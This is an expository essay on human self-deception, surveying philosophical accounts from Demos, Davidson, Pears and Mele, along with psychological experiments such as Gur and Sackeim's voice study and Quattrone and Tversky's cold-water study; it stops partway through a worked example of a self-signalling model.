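# Self-deception as a conflict of belief and desire

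## What self-deception is and why it is puzzling

Self-deception is a form of motivated irrationality in which a person holds on to a claim, or appears to, because of what she wants or feels, although her evidence suggests it is false. Most theories of self-deception come from philosophers, but psychologists, psychiatrists and biologists have also worked on it. They disagree about almost every aspect of it, including its definition, and a few philosophers have concluded that self-deception is impossible.

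An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006, revised 2023) illustrates most of the difficulties. Ellen, a student, says she is doing well in her biology class, but her grades are poor. She systematically avoids looking at her quiz and test results, saying she doesn't need to because she knows she missed nothing. When her teacher tries to catch her after class to discuss her grades, she rushes off, and when the teacher sends an email with the subject line "your class performance", she ignores it. She projects calm and confidence, but the prospect of seeing the results, talking to the teacher or reading the email gives her a flash of dread and a pit in her stomach.

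To believe something, in the ordinary sense, is to take it to be true. Someone who believes that a shop is open will say so, plan around it, and be surprised to find the door locked. To desire something is to want it to be so, and a desire moves a person to bring that thing about. An avowal is a sincere statement of one's own belief or desire, as when Ellen says that she is doing well. Avoidance behavior is steering clear of evidence, people or topics that might show the avowed claim to be false, as Ellen does when she leaves the results unread, hurries out and ignores the email.

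Throughout, p is the proposition that the person avows, and not-p is what the evidence supports. For Ellen, p is "I am doing well in biology". She wants p to be true, so hers is what Mele (2000), in *Self-Deception Unmasked*, calls a "straight" case. He contrasts it with "twisted" cases, in which the person wants p to be false, such as an insecure husband who believes on flimsy evidence that his wife is having an affair. Mele mostly treats belief as all or nothing, but he says readers who prefer degrees of belief can take "believes that p" to mean having confidence in p above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

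The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a minimal definition of self-deception in two parts. Some motivation or emotion leads a person to seem to acquire and keep a false belief despite evidence to the contrary, and the person may behave in ways that suggest some awareness of the truth. Because the definition uses "seem" and "may", it is acceptable both to theorists who think the person does not really hold the false belief and to those who think the person has no hidden knowledge of the truth.

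In *Self-Deception*, Isern-Mas and Hannikainen (2024) found in experiments that laypeople treat features such as intent, a change of belief, or a motive as sufficient for self-deception but not necessary. They suggest that the lay concept may work by resemblance to typical examples. If so, any definition that requires one of these features will exclude cases that many people would call self-deception.

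### Lying, error, wishful thinking and willful ignorance

On the standard philosophical definition, reported in *Lying and Deception*, a liar says something she believes to be false with the intent to deceive. A student who has read his failing marks and tells his parents that he passed is lying. He knows that he believes he failed, and he wants them to believe otherwise. Ellen's statement is an avowal, so it expresses what she takes herself to think. Other people would find it hard to tell the difference, since Ellen could say the same words and avoid the same email if she were lying. Mary Haight, one of the philosophers who deny that self-deception is possible, builds on this difficulty. Baghramian and Nicholson's *The Puzzle of Self-Deception* reports her view that supposed self-deceivers are really deceiving other people in some way.

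People can make honest errors without any motive. Mele once mistakenly told his daughter that her schoolbooks were on his desk. They both believed it, and neither had any stake in its being true. If the school had accidentally shown Ellen another student's good marks, her confidence would be the same kind of error, and seeing her own marks would correct it.

Wishful thinking involves a motive. A job applicant who has heard nothing from the employer, but feels sure of the job because he wants it, is a wishful thinker. He has no evidence either way. According to Baghramian and Nicholson, desire produces the wishful thinker's belief without supporting evidence, whereas the self-deceiver keeps a belief despite evidence against it. On their account, the applicant becomes self-deceived if a rejection letter comes and he decides that it must have been meant for someone else. Philosophers who think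 that self-deception is intentional locate the difference in the intention, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so for them dismissing the letter would not be enough without that intention.

People also tend to think too well of themselves. Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, calls this self-inflation bias and sets it apart because no specific desire drives it and no conflict in behavior accompanies it. The survey results that Mele quotes at the start of his book may be largely of this kind. In one, 94 percent of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. Such figures do not show that any particular professor is in Ellen's condition, though they make motivated belief look common.

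Willful ignorance is the state closest to self-deception. Lynch, in *Willful Ignorance and Self-Deception*, describes Burke, who has symptoms that could come from a harmless condition or from an incurable and usually fatal one. Burke avoids the doctor because, if he has the fatal disease, he would rather not know. On Lynch's analysis, a willfully ignorant person has a warranted suspicion of some truth that she arguably ought to know. She knows of a reasonable way to find out but does not take it because she does not want to know. She must have a suspicion and nothing stronger or weaker, because if she believed the unwelcome truth we could hardly call her ignorant, and if she felt sure of the opposite she would not count as avoiding finding out.

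Van Leeuwen's willfully ignorant person, by contrast, does hold a comforting belief. She has no evidence yet that it is false, and she protects it by avoiding situations that might unsettle it. In Richard Holton's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia summarizes, the person also has a cherished belief and would readily admit that she ignores certain data to protect it. Lynch and Holton agree at least that a person can be aware of her own willful ignorance. Burke could truthfully say, "I don't know what these symptoms mean and I don't want to." Ellen could not say the equivalent and remain self-deceived because, in Lynch's view, becoming fully aware of one's self-deception dispels it.

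Lynch adds that the willfully ignorant avoid the evidence, while self-deceivers have already met it and have to explain it away. By that test Ellen is an awkward example of self-deception, since she mostly avoids the evidence. Lynch partly answers this by arguing that anyone who avoids unwelcome evidence must have some reason to expect bad news, and that this reason is itself unwelcome evidence. The teacher's approach and the subject line would qualify, but they may show only that Ellen could be doing badly, and Burke is in roughly the same position. Ellen differs from Burke mainly in claiming to know already that she missed nothing.

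In the survey *From Anecdotes to Real-Life Examples* (2025), participants reported that they had kept a self-deception going largely by ignoring or avoiding contradictory evidence, and that new evidence and other people's reactions had led them to give it up. Such reports are limited because people can describe only the self-deceptions they have since recognized.

### The two paradoxes

The word "self-deception" suggests that a person does to herself what one person does to another. The comparison has real attractions. It explains why self-deception differs from mere error, since deceit is no accident, and it explains why we hold self-deceivers responsible. It also leads quickly to trouble. Take a dealer who sells a car with a failing engine, and let p be the claim that the engine is sound. In a typical deception of this kind:

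1. The dealer believes not-p.
2. The dealer causes the customer to believe p.
3. The dealer does this intentionally.

If Ellen is both deceiver and victim, she believes as deceiver that she is not doing well and as victim that she is. She has also brought about the second belief on purpose. The static paradox comes from her holding both beliefs, and the dynamic paradox from her intentionally causing the second.

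The static paradox is the puzzle of how one mind can believe p and not-p at the same time. How bad this is depends on the exact description. Write B(p) for "Ellen believes that p". Three descriptions are easy to run together:

- B(p) and not B(p): she has the belief and lacks it. This is a contradiction, and it can be true of nobody.
- B(p and not-p): she has one belief, whose content is a contradiction.
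- B(p) and B(not-p): she has two beliefs that cannot both be true.

The comparison with the dealer yields only the last of these, which philosophers call the dual-belief requirement. Baghramian and Nicholson point out that it is not a straightforward logical contradiction, though they still find it "intuitively jarring if not absurd". Showing that it is impossible takes a further premise. One candidate, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* reports as a common view, is that believing one proposition rules out believing its negation. B(not-p) then implies not B(p), and the first description follows. Another is that a person conscious of both beliefs would have to combine them, and no one can knowingly believe p and not-p in a single thought. Someone who rejects both premises can say that Ellen's two beliefs are strange but not impossible.

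Treating belief as a degree of confidence gives a similar result. If belief is confidence above 0.5, and Ellen's confidence in p and her confidence in not-p add up to 1, she cannot believe both, because a confidence of 0.6 in p leaves 0.4 for not-p. She could believe both only if the two confidences added up to more than 1.

The paradox also assumes that the two beliefs overlap in time. Mele, citing Roy Sorensen, shows that they need not overlap when one person deceives another. A man posts a letter in which he claims that p, though he believes not-p. Before the letter arrives, he comes to believe p himself. He has deceived the reader, but he never believed not-p while the reader believed p. Still, this case is unusual, and a theorist can insist that self-deception follows the usual pattern.

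The dynamic paradox is the puzzle of how an intention to deceive oneself can succeed. Van Leeuwen derives it from the premise that deceiving requires an intention to cause a false belief. On that premise, Ellen must intend to cause a false belief in herself. People usually have access to their own intentions, so she would know what she was doing. But a trick does not work on someone who knows about it, such as a customer who sees what the dealer is doing, and it is hard to see why the trick should work better when dealer and customer are the same person.

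If no intention guides self-deception, Mele asks, what motivates and directs it? Ellen's avoidance, for example, is well targeted. She ignores the email about her performance and runs from the person who knows her grades.

Both paradoxes depend on the claim that a deceiver, by definition, knows the truth and misleads on purpose. Mele denies this. The *Oxford English Dictionary* gives one sense of "deceive" as "to cause to believe what is false", and in that sense he deceived his daughter about the schoolbooks without meaning to and without disbelieving what he told her. *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception* (2025) replies to a version of the story with a son and some keys. It argues that the father did not deceive his son, because he meant to inform him and misled him by mistake. The article proposes that behavior is deceptive when its function is to mislead, whether or not anyone intends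 it to.

Dictionary definitions cannot settle this question, and Mele does not rely on them. He concedes that the weaker sense of the word matters little if typical self-deception has the structure of typical deceit, but he doubts that it does. Stock examples feature people who believe, against strong evidence, that a spouse is faithful, that their children do not use drugs, or that they themselves are not seriously ill. It is not obvious that such people start out knowing the truth and then try to make themselves believe the opposite.

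A minority of philosophers accept the paradoxes and conclude that self-deception is impossible. David Kipp holds that no motive or strategy could keep a would-be self-deceiver from realizing that the belief is false. Most philosophers accept that self-deception occurs and reject part of the comparison with deceiving another person or part of the ordinary picture of the mind. Some divide the mind so that one part can deceive another, some replace the intention to deceive with motivated bias, and some hold that the person neither quite believes p nor quite fails to believe it.

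### What Ellen believes and what she wants

Any account of Ellen has to explain both what she says and what she does. Her avowed attitude is the one she states, and her revealed attitude is the one that best explains what she does. Her avowed belief is p. Some philosophers think that her dodging and dread reveal a belief that not-p, or even knowledge that not-p, but doubt could also explain them. Burke avoids his doctor because he suspects, but does not believe, that he has the fatal disease. Ellen might likewise believe p, have some doubt about it, and ignore the email because of the doubt.

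Her desires are no clearer. Presumably she wants to do well, but if she were acting on that desire, she ought to open the email, since a teacher who wants to discuss poor grades could help her. Van Leeuwen gives the example of a parent whose self-deception about a son's talent for math may keep the parent from ever finding him the tutor he needs. Another possibility is that Ellen wants to believe that she is doing well, and leaving the results unread helps her keep that belief. Or she may simply want not to find out. Burke has that desire, and it gives him no reason to tell people he is healthy, so in Ellen it would explain the ignored email better than her cheerful claim to be doing well. She may also have all of these desires at once. Van Leeuwen notes that theorists disagree over whether a desire that p or a desire to believe that p is characteristic of self-deception. The jealous husband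 is a problem for the first answer, because he does not want p to be true.

The beliefs we attribute to Ellen also limit the desires we can use to explain why she ignores the email. If she already knows that she is doing badly, the explanation cannot be a wish not to find out. She must have some other desire, perhaps not to think about her grades or not to have to talk about them. If she only suspects that she is doing badly, a wish not to find out is enough to explain why she ignores the email. Her rush from the classroom is consistent with both explanations.

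## Intention and the divided mind, 1960 to 2000

In 1960 Raphael Demos published "Lying to Oneself", an early article in the modern debate. He held that a person who deceives himself believes both p and not-p. This view leads to the static paradox, which some philosophers thought had no solution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Paluch (1967), Haight (1980) and Kipp (1980) as skeptics about whether self-deception is possible. Steffan Borge joined them in 2003. According to Baghramian and Nicholson, he argued that philosophers escape the paradoxes only by giving up either the "self" or the "deception" in self-deception.

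Skeptics still have to explain what people like Ellen are doing. Haight thought that they were deceiving other people, and Borge thinks that they fail to understand their own emotions. *The irrational project* (Griffioen, 2010) describes two more answers using an imaginary neurologist named Parker, an expert on Parkinson's disease, which runs in his family. His hands tremble, he stumbles over nothing and he has begun to shuffle, but he says he is only under stress at work. A skeptic could say that Parker has made an unmotivated mistake, either by overlooking the evidence, missing what it implies or misjudging what he himself believes. Or the skeptic could say that Parker has a compulsion to deny the disease whatever he learns. The first answer is hard to believe of an expert, and it does not explain why Parker avoids discussing his symptoms with his colleagues. The second explains the avoidance,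 but it implies that Parker could not have done better, and people usually think that a self-deceiver could.

Intentionalists hold that Parker means to bring about his comforting belief, that he is irrational by his own standards, and that other people can sometimes see the strain. Griffioen quotes the psychotherapist David Shapiro, who noticed that some patients say things like "I know I did the right thing!" too loudly and while looking past the listener, as if practicing a speech. She takes this as a sign that such a patient is at odds with himself. But Shapiro's observation is a clinical impression, and a patient who merely had doubts might talk the same way.

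### Davidson's boundary

The best-known intentionalist account comes from the American philosopher Donald Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, a posthumous collection that includes his essays "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982) and "Deception and Division" (1986). He starts from how we explain people's actions. A man exercises because he wants to be healthy and believes that exercise will make him so. His belief and desire cause the exercise and also show what made it reasonable to him. Irrational beliefs are hard to explain this way, because a good enough reason would make the belief rational. A blind physical force can't explain them either, because its effects are not the kind of thing that can be rational or irrational. Davidson concludes that the explanation requires a mental cause that is not a reason for what it causes.

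One person's wish often causes another person's action without being a reason for it. Someone who wants a neighbor to come into his garden grows a beautiful flower there, and the neighbor, who knows nothing of the wish, comes in to look. The wish caused the visit, but it was not the neighbor's reason for visiting. Davidson suggests that the same thing can happen within one mind if the mind has parts. Each part is more consistent than the whole, and a thought in one part can cause a thought in another without being a reason for it.

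Davidson's example of contradictory beliefs is a man who believes that he is bald and also believes that he is not. Davidson thinks this is possible. He denies that holding one belief rules out holding the other, and he denies that the two add up to a single belief that the man is both bald and not bald. He thinks nothing a person could say or do would be good enough grounds for attributing that single belief to anyone, because we identify a person's beliefs partly by their logical relations to one another. When someone seems to accept a plain contradiction, we should therefore suspect that we have misinterpreted him. The man must hold both beliefs without putting them together, and a theory has to allow for that.

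Davidson shows how someone could get into such a state with the case of Carlos, who is about to take a driving test.

1. Carlos has failed the test twice, and his instructor has said discouraging things. On the other hand, he knows the examiner and trusts his own charm. He judges that the evidence as a whole points to failure.
2. The thought of failing again is painful to him, so he has a motive for becoming someone who believes that he will pass.
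3. He reasons that it is better to avoid pain and that believing he will fail is painful. Since he has to take the test anyway, it would be better to believe that he will pass.
4. He acts on this conclusion. He may look for new evidence in his favor, or he may simply dwell on the good signs and push the bad ones into the background.
5. He comes to believe that he will pass, while remaining aware that his evidence favors failure.

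Davidson finds nothing irrational in the first four steps. Relieving distress is a sensible aim, and a person can pursue it by arranging to have a more cheerful belief. The irrationality comes in at the fifth step. Like most people, Carlos normally follows the requirement of total evidence, which tells him to accept the hypothesis that all his available evidence best supports, but he now departs from it in one case. Davidson calls this lapse "weakness of the warrant". It can happen only if something keeps the requirement away from the belief that he will pass, and Davidson says that a boundary in the mind does this. Drawing the boundary is the irrational step. Carlos's desire to avoid the conclusion causes it, but that desire is no reason to ignore the evidence. In the extreme case Carlos flatly believes that he will fail, and that belief goes behind the boundary too.

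The unwelcome thought remains active there. It made Carlos want the welcome belief, and it must continue to motivate him because reality and memory keep threatening his confidence. In the strongest cases the belief that not-p both causes and sustains the belief that p. Davidson therefore disagrees with the British philosopher David Pears, who thought that the self-deceiver must forget or hide from himself how he came by his belief. Davidson replies that someone who managed this would end up in a "pleasantly consistent frame of mind", and it would be unclear when he was ever irrational.

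The idea of a divided mind also works with degrees of confidence. Davidson thinks people are seldom certain of both p and not-p. More often, a person thinks not-p more likely than p, and this leads him to favor the evidence for p until he is more inclined than not to believe p. If Carlos is 70 percent confident that he will fail and 60 percent confident that he will pass, no single set of probabilities can describe him, because the two figures add up to 130 percent. Two sets could describe him, one for each part of his mind, with each set adding up to 100 percent.

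Davidson has a separate answer to the dynamic paradox. He argues that a liar must intend to represent himself as believing something he does not believe, and must also intend to hide that intention from his hearer. Nobody can hide an intention from himself while carrying it out, so nobody can lie to himself in this strict sense. Self-deception requires less, since a man who deceives himself about his baldness by choosing flattering angles and lighting only has to intend to end up believing that he is not so bald. An intention to change one's own belief is not self-defeating by definition, but it is still hard to carry out. If the man remembers why he chose the lighting, he has a good reason not to trust what he sees in the mirror, and only the boundary within his mind can stop him from using that reason.

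The account therefore depends on the boundary, and Davidson says little about it. He thinks the two sides must overlap almost entirely, because Carlos's belief that he will pass and his belief that he will fail both need a large network of beliefs about tests. Neither side has to be unconscious, but Carlos cannot survey both at once without erasing the boundary and losing one of the beliefs. People do not discover such boundaries by introspection, and Davidson calls them "conceptual aids to the coherent description of genuine irrationalities".

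Griffioen asks how the self-deceiver draws the boundary between her conflicting beliefs. If she does it knowingly, the dynamic paradox returns. If not, she is in the position the skeptics assigned to Parker, either ignorant or driven by something she cannot control. Griffioen cites Sarah Buss's related point about weakness of will, in which a person acts against his own best judgment. Buss argues that, on Davidson's account, such a person can only regard his own action as something that happens to him. Davidson does not explain in detail how people keep opposed beliefs apart, and says only that they can and do. He places a boundary wherever he finds two obviously conflicting beliefs, but this does not explain what has kept the person from bringing them together.

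John Heil doubts that we need to partition the mind. He gives the example of Wayne, who insults a student against his own better judgment, and thinks we can explain this lapse without dividing Wayne's mind. *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*, an article that defends the partition, discusses the example. Davidson himself can describe such a lapse without a partition and introduces one only to explain it. If the partition merely helps us describe the lapse, it doesn't explain much. Heil's example is a weaker challenge in the case of Carlos, who has two conflicting beliefs, whereas wanting to do something while judging it wrong is familiar and involves no contradiction.

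Baghramian and Nicholson raise a different problem, the jealous husband who talks himself into believing what he does not want to be true. They say that intentionalists who hold that self-deceivers aim at beliefs they desire cannot account for him. The objection does not quite fit Davidson, who says that self-deception can produce painful thoughts and gives jealousy and pessimism as examples. He requires a motive for acquiring the belief, which need not be a wish that the belief were true. But he admits that it is hard to say how the motive must relate to the belief, and without an answer it remains unclear why anyone would set out to believe that his wife is unfaithful.

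### Parts that act like people

Pears gave the parts of the mind a more active role. In *Motivated Irrationality* (1984), he puts everything accessible to a person's consciousness into a main system, and whatever else we need to explain what she says and does into a sub-system. Griffioen illustrates the theory with Agnes, whose husband Ralph comes home late smelling of cheap perfume, with lipstick on his collar. Friends have seen him at a romantic restaurant with another woman. Agnes insists a little too strongly that he is faithful, changes the subject when friends bring it up, and avoids places where she might run into him. Her sub-system forms around her wish that Ralph be faithful. It holds what Pears calls a cautionary belief, that her confidence in Ralph comes from the wish and goes against the evidence. If she became fully conscious of this belief, she would probably change her mind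 about him.

On this theory, the cautionary belief in most cases of self-deception lies just below consciousness and can briefly become conscious when new evidence turns up. That would account for Agnes's bouts of anxiety and for the dread Ellen feels when she sees her teacher's email. On Griffioen's reading, the theory would also avoid the static paradox, because the sub-system can operate with a belief about Agnes's evidence, and no part of her mind has to believe that Ralph is unfaithful. Other sources, however, including the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, classify Pears among those who accept the dual-belief requirement.

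The sub-system must also deceive intentionally. Pears wrote in 1991 that it is a separate center of agency without being a separate center of consciousness. He said its behavior shows that it knows what it is doing and why, although it cannot avow its intention. He denied that this makes it a tiny person inside the head. Griffioen replies that knowing what one is doing and why requires some capacity to reflect, which Pears does not grant the sub-system. If it acts for reasons that are not available to it, we may need another agent behind it to hold those reasons.

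She also asks what the sub-system wants. It might want to protect Agnes from pain, but she points out that a protective motive fits badly with a partygoer who persuades himself that he can have one more drink before driving home. Pears conceded that we do not know how the sub-system influences the main system's thinking.

Other philosophers went further in dividing the person. Baghramian and Nicholson quote John King-Farlow, who described a person as a large, loose committee with a rotating chair, whose members question, warn, praise and deceive one another. Amélie Rorty argued that we exaggerate the unity of persons. Her example is Dr. Androvna, a cancer specialist who seems blind to her own symptoms. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the deceiving part of the person, in Rorty's account, as a relatively autonomous agent with its own beliefs, desires and intentions. Rorty's self-deceivers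 can recognize that their two beliefs are incompatible and intend to ignore this.

Sissela Bok objected that the inner selves would also have to be split to explain their own self-deception, and so on without end. A defender of Rorty can stop this regress by replying that if one self deceives another, as the dealer deceives the customer, neither has to deceive itself. But this reply is open to Mele's complaint, quoted by Baghramian and Nicholson, that such theories have replaced self-deception with "inter-homuncular deception", or deception between little people in the head.

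Mele's complaint has force against Pears and Rorty because their theories make the conscious person a victim. Suppose that a company's sales department hides its losses from the accounts department. We might say loosely that the company has deceived itself, but neither department has deceived itself. Conscious Agnes is like the accounts department. She believes in Ralph on the evidence she is allowed to see, so she is not irrational by her own standards, and it is hard to blame her for what a sub-system did to her. Yet comparing self-deception with deceit was attractive partly because it explained why we blame self-deceivers. The complaint has less force against Davidson's account, because Carlos himself wants the belief, reasons about how to get it and acts on his reasoning. But he does all this knowingly, so he faces the dynamic paradox again.

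### Innocent divisions

Some intentionalists have tried to propose a more modest division of the mind. Brian McLaughlin suggested that a self-deceiver's belief that not-p may be inaccessible to her and still help her acquire an accessible belief that p. Baghramian and Nicholson ask what would keep the first belief inaccessible, and how an inaccessible belief could affect her judgment.

William Talbott (1995) objected to positing any division of the mind beyond those we already use to explain people who are not deceiving themselves. He called those existing divisions "innocent", and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia even intentionalists now seem to agree that an account of self-deception can and should rely on them alone. Ordinary selective attention is a plausible example. Griffioen notes that people who concentrate on one thing filter out distractions but still respond to some of them.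 Talbott also dropped the dual-belief requirement while keeping the intention, as the Internet Encyclopedia explains. An account like his could say that Ellen intends to keep her confidence and steers her attention away from bad news without ever having believed that she is doing badly.

This avoids the static paradox and the little people. The remaining question is whether an innocent division can hide an intention as well as self-deception requires. People carry out many intentions without attending to them. A driver on her usual route home may not be thinking about the route, but if a passenger asks why she turned left, she can tell him at once. Ellen could not easily say that she ignored the email to stay confident, and admitting it would threaten her confidence. An intentionalist therefore has to explain why Ellen, unlike the driver, cannot easily report her intention when asked, and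 selective attention alone does not explain this. Some psychologists believe people can pursue goals flexibly without being conscious of them, which would support Talbott's side, but philosophers dispute whether the psychologists' findings apply to self-deception.

### Deception spread over time

Roy Sorensen (1985) and José Luis Bermúdez (2000) argue that the intention to deceive oneself and the false belief can occur at different times, so self-deception does not require a mind divided into simultaneous parts. Bermúdez thinks we need an intention to explain why people deceive themselves about some of the things they care about and not others.

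In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, an official who has done something illegal destroys the records and creates false diary entries and emails, knowing that she will probably forget having done so. When investigators question her a year later, she has forgotten. She reads the false records and concludes that she was not involved. She never has to believe both that she was involved and that she was not, because she holds the two beliefs at different times. Although she intended to deceive herself, she could still be taken in because she had forgotten the trick by the time it worked.

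Bermúdez supports this with a point about intentions in general. A person who intends to knock on a door knows what she is doing while she does it, but during a long project, he argues, she may stop being aware of the intention that started it. She may not even have to forget her intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of an atheist who sets out to believe in God because it seems the best bet. If he succeeds, he may remember his original motive and decide that God led him to the truth by an unpromising route. Such plans work through what the philosopher Mark Johnston calls "autonomous means", such as the fading of memory or the tendency to believe what one practices, which operate without anyone supervising them.

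The official really does deceive herself. The same person plans the deception and falls for it, so Borge's complaint does not apply to her. But she is a doubtful example, because by the time she believes the false records, she has good evidence for what she believes and has forgotten the evidence against it. Griffioen says the same of someone who falsifies a diary for himself to read in 20 years, or a patient with early Alzheimer's disease who leaves herself a misleading note. None of them seems irrational at the end. Davidson discusses a milder case in a footnote, in which a man with a bad memory writes the wrong date in his appointment book because he wants to miss an unpleasant meeting a year away. Davidson denies that this is a pure case of self-deception, because the man's intention does not sustain his mistaken belief about the date, and what he does need not be irrational.

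Many ordinary cases also happen too fast for the person to forget anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions Mele's example of a philosopher who goes on thinking her article is excellent while she reads the accurate criticisms in the rejection letter. Neil Levy adds that the slow cases often lack the tension found in ordinary self-deception.

The official's case also lacks avoidance behavior. A year later she has no reason to stay away from her diary or dodge the investigators, and she might hand over her files with a clear conscience. Ellen, by contrast, is sure that she missed nothing but still will not look at her results. The official may well avoid questions during the first few months, but she knows then what she did and is behaving like any other guilty person. If she were still uneasy a year later and found excuses not to open one particular folder, she would look much more like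 a self-deceiver. Some present suspicion about the folder's contents would then explain her avoidance, whether or not she had once intended to deceive herself.

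## Experiments on hidden belief and avoidance, 1979 to the present

Philosophers can stipulate what Ellen or Carlos believes, but a psychologist who wants to show that a real person believes both p and not-p needs separate evidence for each belief. The person's own words can be evidence that she believes p, but she will not report believing not-p if she is hiding that belief from herself. Experimenters have therefore looked for signs of it in skin responses, pain tolerance, the speed of people's answers, and decisions such as when to retire.

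### Voices and cold water

The psychologists Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim looked for it with recorded voices. Gur and Sackeim (1979), in *Self-Deception: A Concept in Search of a Phenomenon*, held that people deceive themselves if and only if they meet four conditions:

1. They hold two contradictory beliefs.
2. They hold both at the same time.
3. They are unaware of holding one of them.
4. A motive explains why they are unaware of it.

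Most people dislike the sound of their own recorded voice, which gives them a motive for not recognizing it. Gur and Sackeim played people fragments of speech, asked them to identify each speaker, and measured their skin conductance, which rises when arousal makes the skin sweat. Some participants said their own voice was someone else's, though their skin often reacted as it does when people recognize their own voice. Gur and Sackeim counted the spoken answer as evidence of one belief and the skin response as evidence of the opposite belief. They also found that participants who had experienced failure more often failed to recognize their own voices, while those who had experienced success more often mistook other people's voices for their own. They concluded that some of these mistakes were self-deception.

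The comparison between the groups is evidence of a motive, but it does not show that anyone held two beliefs, which depends on what the skin response means. Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, objects that a voice may produce a skin response more readily than a belief. If so, a listener could respond to her own voice without believing, even unconsciously, that it is hers. Douglas and Gibbins obtained similar results with the voices of acquaintances, so the response may show only that a voice is familiar. A listener can consistently believe that a voice is familiar and that it is not her own. Gibbins and Douglas (1985), in *Voice recognition and self-deception*, maintained that the data could be explained without self-deception. According to Mele, Sackeim later granted that it was unclear whether the skin responses showed belief.

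Skin conductance may also reflect doubt. Romano Cappi, Mirlisenna and colleagues (2026), in *The Body Knows What the Mind Does Not*, had 32 people solve puzzles, then told them at random that they were certainly, or only probably, among the best or the worst performers. Each participant then had to persuade a supposed expert in lie detection that they were among the best. Skin responses were larger when participants were lying than when they were telling the truth. When the feedback was only probable, the responses fell in between, although the researchers had expected them to resemble those of people telling the truth. The study was small, with skin data from only 21 participants in the lying condition. Participants were also instructed to persuade someone else, so they need not have deceived themselves. But if uncertainty alone can raise the response, a listener who was merely unsure about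 a voice might look like one with a hidden belief. Ellen's flash of dread could likewise reflect either uncertainty or a hidden belief.

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, looked for evidence of hidden belief in people's behavior. They asked 38 undergraduates to keep a forearm in circulating cold water until they could no longer stand it. They then told the students that people with a certain inborn heart condition die younger, and that the condition can be detected from the way exercise changes a person's tolerance of cold. Some students heard that exercise raises tolerance in people with the condition, and others heard that it lowers it. All of them then pedaled an exercise bicycle for a minute and put an arm back in the water.

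Most of the students changed their time in the direction that indicated a healthy heart. Nothing they did in the water could affect their hearts, so they were rigging a test of their own health. Most of them denied trying to change their time. A sizable minority admitted it, and these students were pessimistic about their hearts. Their case illustrates the dynamic paradox, because they knew how they had obtained the good result and the result did not reassure them.

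Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of the students who denied trying believed their denial and also believed, without being aware of it, that they had tried. Mele accepts that the students tried, that they had a motive, and that most of the denials were sincere, but he rejects the hidden belief. On his reading, the students tried to produce a certain change because they wanted healthy hearts and believed the change would be a good sign. The same motive led them to believe that they were not trying. He compares them to a woman who enrolls in law school because she wants her parents' love. She may believe that she is enrolling only because she wants to be a lawyer, and she need not have a hidden belief about her real reason.

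In *Self-deception as self-signalling* (2010), the psychologist Danica Mijović-Prelec and the economist Dražen Prelec say they think this attributes too much to motivation. They point out that whatever shifts a student's tolerance has to register both the time she would naturally have lasted and the time she is aiming for. It also has to create evidence, whereas the heavy coffee drinkers in a study by Ziva Kunda had only to find fault with an article about the dangers of caffeine. The difference is real, but a person can register something without believing it. Someone talking in a noisy room raises her voice by about the right amount without any belief about how loudly she would have spoken in a quiet one.

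Quattrone and Tversky suggested that the students could easily deny trying because most people think heart responses and pain thresholds are beyond voluntary control. A student could therefore assume she had not changed hers on purpose. Later experiments also suggest that self-deception needs this kind of leeway. In *Self-deception requires vagueness*, Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010) ran four related experiments in which people tracked a dot, and found self-deception only when the feedback on performance was vague.

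More recently, in *The influence of different negative feedback on the decay of self-deception*, researchers gave some people hints to the answers on a test. These participants cheated, came to think well of their own performance, and stayed optimistic about later tests. Ambiguous bad news reduced their optimism, while unambiguous bad news removed it for the next two tests. Some of the optimism may have been an honest mistake, since people may not know how much a hint has helped them. But the pattern would make sense of Ellen's behavior, because a general feeling that she is doing well can survive a teacher's worried look more easily than a marked quiz.

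### Mele's challenge

Mele ended his 1997 article with a challenge to provide convincing evidence of a self-deceiver who meets the dual-belief requirement. He did not claim that such cases were impossible, but he expected them to be exceptions.

The challenge is hard to meet because doubt could explain conflicting conduct, as it could in Ellen's case. Mele says the same of a husband who assures his friends that his wife is faithful but treats her with distrust.

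Even when no emotion is involved, it is hard to tell whether someone holds two contradictory beliefs. A woman sets her watch a few minutes fast to make herself punctual. Weeks later someone asks her the time, and she looks at the watch and says "11:10". When asked whether the watch is accurate, she remembers and says it is really a little earlier. She might seem to have believed, when she first answered, both that it was 11:10 and that it was not. But perhaps she had not forgotten setting the watch fast but did not infer that it was earlier than 11:10. Or perhaps she has a policy of acting as if the watch were right and does not believe what it shows. Mele leaves readers to work out what would count as convincing evidence that she held both beliefs.

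### Sending a signal to oneself

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec wanted a theory of people who seem to be in real conflict, and they begin with an incident that one of them saw at a sherry party. A graduate student with nothing to show for about six years of work announced that she would finish her dissertation within the year. When a friend laughed and said she would never finish it, she threw her sherry at him. She may have been convinced of what she said, or she may have known how poor her prospects were and felt she had to say it anyway. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec think both kinds of case occur. They also think that a mere bias in judgment does not explain why people become so angry when someone challenges such a belief.

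Their model distinguishes three levels of belief. Deep belief drives action, including what the person says, but she cannot discover it by introspection. Stated belief is what she says. Experienced belief is what she concludes about herself from having said it, and it determines how she feels afterward. She attempts self-deception when her stated belief differs from her deep belief, and she succeeds if her experienced belief comes to match what she said.

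People make the attempt because their own choices can bring them good or bad news about themselves. Economists use the word utility for the value that a person gets from something. In the model, the total utility of an action has two parts:

Total utility = outcome utility + λ × diagnostic utility

Outcome utility is the action's ordinary value to the person, which something like the discomfort of a cold arm would lower. Diagnostic utility is the value of what she learns from the action about some hidden characteristic, and λ (lambda) is the weight she gives to that news. Diagnostic utility equals the average value of the possible characteristics, weighted by the probabilities she gives them after acting, minus the same average weighted by the probabilities she started with.

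Nora, an invented participant in the cold-water experiment, has heard that holding on longer after exercise is a sign of a healthy heart. She thinks there is a 50 percent chance that her heart is healthy. Learning for certain that it is healthy would be worth 100 to her, and learning that it is not would be worth 0. She can take her arm out at her natural limit, or she can hold on for another 15 seconds, which would cause pain worth −12 to her. Her λ is 0.5.

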